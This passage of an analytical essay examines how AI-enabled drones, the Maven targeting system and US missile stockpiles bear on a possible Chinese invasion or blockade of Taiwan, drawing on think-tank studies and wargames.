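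But searching is slow. A drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour takes 2.7 hours to reach a ship's last known position 500 kilometers away. By then, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 70,000 square kilometers. If the drone can recognize a ship up to five kilometers to either side, it searches 1,850 square kilometers an hour, so covering the circle would take 38 hours even if the ship then stopped. The attacker therefore needs many drones or fresh information about where the ship is. American satellites and patrol aircraft are good at providing this, so autonomy does not make them less valuable.

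### Does a lead in AI produce better drones?

Scharre thinks the United States and China are already close to parity in AI, with Chinese models trailing the best American ones by only a few months. Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. Many of the Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the leading models. In early December 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

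Because AI spreads this quickly, Scharre cares more about who adopts it first than about who invents it. Horowitz similarly told ChinaTalk he worried that American companies might lead in AI while their government adopted it slowly, and that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

The main reply is that a copied model still needs chips to run on. Scharre emphasizes this himself, comparing a country's stock of chips to its factories in the industrial age. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, so it does not measure each country's total computing power or how much of it would go to the military.

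American companies also keep some of their strongest models from the public. Scharre thinks withholding them, along with export controls and action against distillation, could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. But he criticizes the US government for approving sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, although none of the chips had arrived by April.

These advantages matter little inside a small drone, which cannot carry a data center's chips or reach a data center by radio once jamming has cut the link. It has to run a small program on a computer that costs between $100 and a few hundred dollars. Large computers help train such programs, but software that recognizes propane tanks is far simpler than a chatbot, and Russia has built it under sanctions.

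The United States leads in chip design, but its chips still end up in enemy weapons. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

The American lead should matter more in larger machines. An uncrewed jet that costs $30 million has the space and electrical power for much better computers, and its software has to do harder tasks, such as flying in formation with a crewed fighter. Few countries could copy the whole aircraft even if they had the AI.

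Combat experience may also help the United States, because recognition software improves with pictures of real targets hidden under nets, smoke and mud. Ukraine and Russia have collected the most of these pictures. Ukraine has invited Western companies to test weapons there since July 2025, and Ruzic reports that the American software company Palantir and dozens of startups have tested AI-enabled drones through Ukraine's Brave1 program. China has no comparable war to learn from, although pictures of Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields are of limited use for recognizing Chinese ships.

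### Maven and the war with Iran

The clearest American lead is in planning. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, Feldstein (2026) says that Maven identified and ranked targets, produced coordinates, recommended weapons and drafted legal justifications during the war with Iran. Commanders then approved each strike. Feldstein says that at the time the system ran on Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

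American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to a book that Feldstein quotes, the United States could previously hit fewer than 100 targets a day, Maven raised this to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. American forces never came close to hitting 5,000 a day. They struck about 13,000 targets by the ceasefire, averaging roughly 320 a day after the first day. By then, the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets limited them more than the speed of planning did.

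Maven also suggests that a rival with equally good AI models would still be behind. Feldstein writes that planning strikes in the 2003 Iraq war took about 2,000 people, and that by 2020 Maven let 20 soldiers do the same amount of work. Maven did not include Claude until later, so most of the saving in staff came from years of connecting databases and sensors. Scharre expects China's military to have models as capable as those in Maven within months. It may, but it would also need to connect its own databases and sensors and get used to working with them.

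Faster targeting can weaken human review. In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or "one decision every 72 seconds." The two figures agree only if 20 people share the work, each making 50 decisions an hour. Feldstein argues that someone with so little time will tend to approve whatever the software proposes, and that Maven removed some steps at which people used to catch mistakes.

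One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed about 120 children according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and more than 150 according to Feldstein, who cites The New York Times. The cause is in dispute:

- American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
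- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any.
- The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

These explanations can overlap. Planners working slowly can also bomb a school if their records describe it as a military building, but they have more time to check the records or listen to a warning. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether slower planning would have prevented the strike.

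### Who will put them into service first?

A country that tolerates mistakes can field autonomous weapons sooner. Molfar and AIN argue that even an error rate of 25 percent hardly matters if the drones are cheap and numerous. They are right about the money, since an attacker that wastes a quarter of its drones has to buy only a third more to get the same number of hits. But civilians suffer much of the other harm from these errors, and Russia has shown in Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv that it will accept this. An American government and the allies whose bases it needs would find that harder to accept.

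Ruzic blames the slow pace of American programs on the many reviews they must pass, including demands for human control, extensive testing and software that can explain its decisions. Wang Ronghui, writing in the Chinese military's newspaper, treats the time Western forces spend on human review as a weakness to attack. Ruzic thinks China is designing its forces around that weakness, though he concedes he must infer much of this from outside.

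His main example of faster adoption is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and has used smuggled Nvidia modules. Russia claims that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets. But in a January 2026 attack he describes, reconnaissance drones first found the target and sent its coordinates. The Lancet is better evidence that Russia can modify a cheap weapon quickly than that Russia gains much by removing human control.

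Ruzic also calls Ukraine's military the fastest in the world at adapting AI, and Ukraine is a democracy. Its speed comes from the threat to its survival and from engineers who work beside the troops. The requirement for human control is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for the United States than slow purchasing and the lack of an urgent need.

Commanders can also keep control by setting limits before launch. *The Autonomous Battlefield* gives the example of drones that may attack armored vehicles within a set corridor but need a person's approval within 500 meters of a school or hospital. If jamming cut the link, the drones would have to hold fire within those 500 meters but could keep fighting elsewhere in the corridor. An army needs tested tactics and trained officers to write such orders well. In March 2026 the American services had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. Ukraine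 was updating its drone software every two weeks, while NATO needed 15 to 20 months to revise a doctrine.

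## What would uncrewed machines change in a war over Taiwan?

A war over Taiwan would involve much longer distances than the ground war in Ukraine, and software that can help a drone find its target does not help it fly farther. China claims Taiwan and says it may take the island by force. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, but it plans for a war there. Close to Taiwan's coast, both Taiwan and China could use cheap machines in large numbers. American forces would mostly have to fight from bases hundreds or thousands of kilometers away, and machines that can cover such distances cost more.

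### Which machines could reach the fighting?

The strait between Taiwan and mainland China is about 170 kilometers wide (Pettyjohn and Campbell, *Hellscape for Taiwan*, CNAS, 2026). The closest large American bases are on the Japanese island of Okinawa, about 600 kilometers from Taiwan and 650 from the Chinese coast. Guam, an American island with major air and naval bases, is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan and 2,900 from the Chinese coast. The table compares these distances with the machines' approximate ranges.

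| Machine | Range | Across the strait (170 km) | China to Okinawa (650 km) | China to Guam (2,900 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 5–50 km | No | No | No |
| Drone boat | 750–800 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| American copy of the Shahed (LUCAS) | About 800 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shahed-136 | 1,000–2,000 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| American uncrewed jet, flying out and back | About 1,300 km | Yes | Yes | No |

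China could launch Shahed-type drones at Taiwan or Okinawa from trucks near its coast. A drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour would cross the strait in about 55 minutes and reach Okinawa in three and a half hours. China would have to carry such drones closer by ship or aircraft to attack Guam, but its longer-range ballistic missiles can reach the island from China.

Taiwan could use every machine in the table, including FPV drones, because an invasion force would eventually have to come to its beaches. The United States would have to refuel the machines or carry them closer to use them from Guam. Some could reach the strait from Okinawa, but Japan would have to agree, and Chinese missiles would threaten the launch sites.

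CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concluded that the region's geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage. Drones with enough range and endurance would cost more than those used in Ukraine, so the Pentagon could buy fewer of them. CNAS suggested storing American short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, because delivering them during one would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport aircraft. But China might treat the shipments as a provocation.

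### A "hellscape" in the strait

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes him as saying the machines would make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month." He expected this to give other American forces time to arrive, not to win the war.

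Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because Taiwan is close enough to use cheap drones. In their version, a Chinese fleet would meet more and more weapons as it approached:

- **80 to 40 kilometers from shore:** attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones and a few cruise missiles strike any ship they find.
- **40 to 5 kilometers:** large Chinese ships stop to launch landing craft. Taiwanese drones drop mines in the craft's path and attack them in salvos of 15 to 20 as they slow down to avoid the mines.
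- **The last 5 kilometers:** soldiers on shore can see the landing craft and attack them with FPV drones, rockets and short-range missiles.
- **The beach:** mines block the exits while drones attack troops and stationary landing craft.

The plan allows for many weapons hitting unimportant ships. To target the valuable ships, Taiwan would need live tracking and long-range communications, which Chinese jamming could cut off.

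An attack drone with a warhead of 50 to 100 kilograms would probably not sink a large ship, but it could wreck the ship's radar or communications. Even a few days of repairs would matter, because China does not have enough landing ships to carry its army across in one trip, and a ship damaged on the first trip would miss the later ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops at a time, whereas the Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day of the Normandy invasion in 1944. China plans to add civilian ships, but most would need a captured port or an artificial harbor to unload.

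Taiwan has few beaches that suit a large landing, so China would have to send landing craft in waves of about 20, and each wave might need only ten minutes to cover the last five kilometers. If 50 FPV crews each flew two drones in that time and did as well as Jajcay's team in Ukraine, they would score about 43 hits, or two per craft. An FPV drone's small charge might not stop a landing craft, which is one reason the plan also includes rockets and missiles.

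All this assumes that enough Taiwanese crews survive the opening bombardment. China would probably begin with thousands of air and missile strikes, and the paper advises Taiwan to hide its forces instead of trying to shoot down every missile. China could then fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to hunt for launchers. To keep those fighters away, Taiwan would need mobile air defenses that switch on their radars only briefly. The drones would therefore still depend on Taiwan's skill in the contest between hiding and finding that Calcara and colleagues described.

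Some of the necessary weapons do not exist yet. Taiwan's current sea mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms each, too much for most drones to carry. One proposal is to develop a new mine weighing 50 to 100 kilograms.

### Taiwan's own drones

Taiwan can make only about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to estimates that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite. Ukraine was using about that many every day in late 2025. Taiwan aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028, roughly 20 times what it can make now. Its manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts, which makes their drones more expensive.

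Taiwan could afford a large number of drones. The $16 billion it is spending on eight submarines would buy more than 450,000 drones at $35,000 each, or half that many if avoiding Chinese parts doubled the price. Submarines can do things drones cannot, such as threaten Chinese ships far from Taiwan. President Lai Ching-te's proposed special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, roughly $40 billion, set aside NT$900 billion for American weapons and only NT$300 billion for Taiwanese ones, with no amount specified for drones.

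The United States has been slow to deliver weapons to Taiwan. It has approved the sale of 291 Altius and 720 Switchblade attack drones, according to FlightGlobal. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* reports that the Altius is part of a backlog of American weapons worth about $32 billion. Ukraine could wait for weapons because its allies kept sending them by road and rail throughout the war, but an island under attack would have to fight mainly with what it already had.

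Taiwan also needs to learn how to use its drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude from limited public information that its military mostly plans to use them for reconnaissance and short-range attacks on soldiers and vehicles. They found no discussion of drone boats, underwater drones or interceptor drones, and say most training covers only the basic operation of small drones. Unless its plans and training change, a larger stockpile would do little to stop a fleet.

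### What China could do with its drones

China could use drones to wear down air defenses before its missiles and aircraft arrive, much as Iran did over five days at a base in Jordan. China has far more missiles than Iran, so it could follow the drones with a much larger attack within hours.

Drones could also attack parked aircraft, fuel tanks and radars at the American bases on Okinawa, which Chinese missiles already threaten.

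Drones may be most valuable for surveillance. To hit a moving ship with a long-range antiship missile, a military must know roughly where the ship is, and a drone that can stay in the air for many hours can keep reporting the ship's position. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study by an American research center that works mainly for the US Navy, adds that China could launch drone swarms against ships from land, other ships or aircraft. American ships would then have to watch for small drones even beyond the range of those launched from land.

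The Washington Times (2025) described a US Air Force report on three Chinese ideas for using swarms. In "goose flock" warfare, a group of drones carries out a sequence of tasks such as scouting and jamming. The other two are "bee swarm" warfare, which relies on large numbers of small drones, and "mothership" warfare, in which a large craft releases smaller ones. These are plans and experiments, and China has never used a swarm in combat. Its existing equipment is more conventional:

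| System | Purpose | Public evidence of its status |
|---|---|---|
| BZK-005 and TB-001 | Long-range surveillance; the TB-001 can also carry weapons | In service; Japan's military often tracks them near its southern islands |
| WZ-7 | High-altitude surveillance | In service |
| Converted J-6 fighters | Old jets without pilots, useful as decoys or crude cruise missiles | Satellite images have shown them at airfields opposite Taiwan |
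| GJ-11 | Stealthy attack drone | The air force has released video of it flying with crewed fighters; numbers unknown |
| Jiu Tian | Large drone that can release smaller ones | Displayed in 2024; first flew in December 2025 |
| Large uncrewed submarines | Possibly laying mines or attacking ships | Displayed at a parade in Beijing in September 2025; readiness unknown |

China could use surveillance drones to find American ships and old fighters converted into drones to draw fire, while its missiles did most of the damage. This would require no breakthrough in autonomy. The Center for a New American Security concluded in 2024 that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion, because it already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones. China's factories could also replace losses faster. It is much less certain whether its officers could coordinate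 thousands of drones, missiles and ships while under attack.

### What the wargames found

CNAS based that judgment partly on a tabletop exercise, in which participants worked through a scenario where China invaded Taiwan and the United States intervened. The exercise was meant to develop new ways of using drones, so it did not measure how likely either side was to win. CNAS also collected data on transfers of military drones between 1995 and 2023 and studied how armies had used drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. It concluded that drones alone would not win the war and that the United States needed more "good enough" long-range drones.

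Earlier games were more encouraging for the United States. The research organization RAND and the US Air Force simulated wars over Taiwan in which American forces had a large swarm of small drones over the strait. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes the swarm as decisive, but nobody had built the swarm that the players used. According to CNAS, a 2020 RAND report concluded that hundreds of cheap, networked drones could guide American long-range antiship missiles toward a Chinese fleet. In that role, the drones would mainly find ships for the missiles to sink.

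Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) used a calculation rather than a wargame to estimate what would happen if Taiwan fired 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon antiship missiles at a Chinese fleet in one raid. They assumed that the drones were fairly unreliable and that the missiles had no GPS or updates on the ships' positions. They estimated that the raid would damage about ten ships, and that the drones would account for only two or three of them.

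On those figures, a missile is about five or six times as likely as a drone to damage a ship, but drones cost less per ship damaged. At $35,000 each, 100 drones cost $3.5 million, or about $1.4 million per ship damaged. Harpoons cost well over $1 million each, or at least $7 million per ship damaged. This comparison overstates the drones' advantage, because a drone that can recognize a ship costs more than a basic Shahed, and a Harpoon does more damage. But some of the missiles' success may be due to the drones distracting the defenses.

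China has more than 140 major warships, not counting its landing craft or any civilian ships it adds. Taiwan would need seven such raids to damage 70 ships at the same rate, using 700 drones and 350 missiles in total. Later raids might damage more ships because the Chinese fleet would be running out of interceptors, or fewer because China had found the launchers.

War games and calculations like these cannot show how well drones would work, because their designers have to assume how many drones would get past jamming, find a ship and hit it. Optimistic assumptions will make the drones look decisive. Players also do not face broken radios, bad weather or fear, and they may know more about the enemy than real commanders would. Games are better at revealing problems that planners have overlooked, such as American drones that cannot reach the strait from any base likely to survive. CNAS's finding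 about distance is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many ships a swarm would sink.

### Too few missiles for a war with China

If American drones mainly guide missiles, they are useful only while the missiles last. In August 2026 the Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* compared American stocks of four kinds of interceptor missile (Patriot, THAAD, and the ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6) with a modeled estimate of the number needed to deter China or win a long war. The United States had less than 10 percent of the required total. If China attacked American bases with even a fraction of its missiles, American forces would run out of interceptors within the first few days.

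The requirement depends on how many missiles Heritage expects China to fire and how long it expects the war to last. But even if the model overstated the requirement threefold, the United States would have less than a third of what it needed. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China* points out that American ships would depend on bases such as Guam and Okinawa for repairs and supplies, so a shortage of interceptors on land would also weaken the Navy.

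CSIS reached a similar conclusion in November, in a study by Park (2026), *Munition Inventories*, and Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel. They found that the United States had enough missiles to fight Iran again, but that there was "great concern" about a war with China. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) reports their estimates of how much of each prewar stock the United States had used:

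| Weapon | Use | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | About two-thirds |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | About half |
| Tomahawk | Attacking land targets from ships and submarines | About a third |
| JASSM | Attacking land targets from aircraft | About a third |

The war with Iran strained a supply of advanced missiles that was already limited. Cancian told the Associated Press that after the Cold War the Pentagon expected short, regional wars and ordered few advanced missiles, so companies kept their factories small (PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*). In August, CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East for the war.

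The United States still has plenty of accurate bombs and missiles with ranges below 300 miles (about 480 kilometers). They carry as much explosive as the scarce long-range missiles, but aircraft have to fly much closer to the target to use them. American aircraft could do this over Iran because they controlled the air. CSIS warns that they might not be able to control the air near China, whose air defenses are far more extensive and would take much longer to suppress.

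Low American munitions stocks matter more for how a war would go than for whether China would start one. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* shares the concern about the shortages, but argues that President Xi Jinping would not risk a great-power war because of weapons inventories alone. An invasion could fail for many other reasons, and China could not be sure how quickly American factories would replenish the stocks.

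### Could cheap drones fill the gap?

In *Out of Ammo*, Doshi, Dumbacher, Horowitz and colleagues (2026) think cheap weapons are the most realistic way to strengthen American forces within two years. They argue that factories cannot make enough advanced missiles, submarines or fighters in that time, whatever reforms the government adopts. They want the Pentagon to buy large numbers of attack drones, inexpensive cruise missiles and sensors, and to use them alongside the advanced weapons it already has.

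Cheap drones would do little about the shortage of interceptors, because they cannot stop ballistic missiles, which are the greater danger to American bases near China. Shelters, decoys and spreading aircraft among more airfields would help more.

Drones could replace some long-range strike missiles, but fewer than you would expect from their price. A JASSM missile carries a 1,000-pound warhead. The target drone that SpektreWorks turned into LUCAS carries up to 40 pounds, so it would take 25 of them to deliver the same weight. At $35,000 each, they would cost $875,000, not much less than a JASSM, which costs more than $1 million. Many small explosions can destroy more aircraft or radars than one large one, but they cannot break open a hardened shelter. Drones therefore make the most sense against fragile targets, which would save JASSMs for hardened ones.

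Range is a harder limit, since LUCAS could barely reach the strait from Okinawa and could not reach it from Guam. The short-range drones that the Pentagon is buying through Drone Dominance would be useless unless they were already on Taiwan or nearby islands. CSIS calculates that the United States and Taiwan need hundreds of thousands of small, expendable machines, but it bases this partly on the war in Ukraine, where both armies can drive drones to the front. The inexpensive cruise missiles that the Air Force wants to buy would suit American forces better, because they fly farther than small drones, and aircraft can carry them closer to the target.

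Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that a war in the Pacific would require some weapons different from those used in Ukraine. They cite Ukraine as evidence that a country can greatly expand production within two years. But the United States would have to make larger machines than Ukraine does, and make them without Chinese parts.

### Which side is defending?

Cheap drones tend to help the defender of nearby territory, but in this war both sides would attack in one place and defend in another. China would be the attacker in the strait, where its ships would have to approach a known coast, slow down and unload under fire. If the United States tried to send help, China would defend the waters around Taiwan against ships and aircraft from across the Pacific. Kallenborn (2023), in *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations*, notes that American ground troops might even have to land on hostile beaches.

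China is in the worse position because its landing craft have to reach the beach. American submarines and bombers can attack the fleet from farther away, and Doshi and colleagues think the United States still has an advantage underwater. American forces can therefore avoid most of China's short-range drones, but only while they have enough long-range weapons. In an invasion, drones would probably help Taiwan more than China if Taiwan had bought enough of them and trained people to use them before the war.

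In a blockade, China would have an easier task than the defenders. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, and China would only have to scare shipping companies away. The Houthis greatly reduced traffic through the Red Sea with far fewer weapons than China has. Taiwan's FPV drones could not protect a tanker hundreds of kilometers from shore, so the Taiwanese or American navy would have to escort ships within reach of Chinese drones, submarines and missiles. If Taiwan builds enough drones to make an invasion look hopeless, China may have more reason to try a blockade instead.
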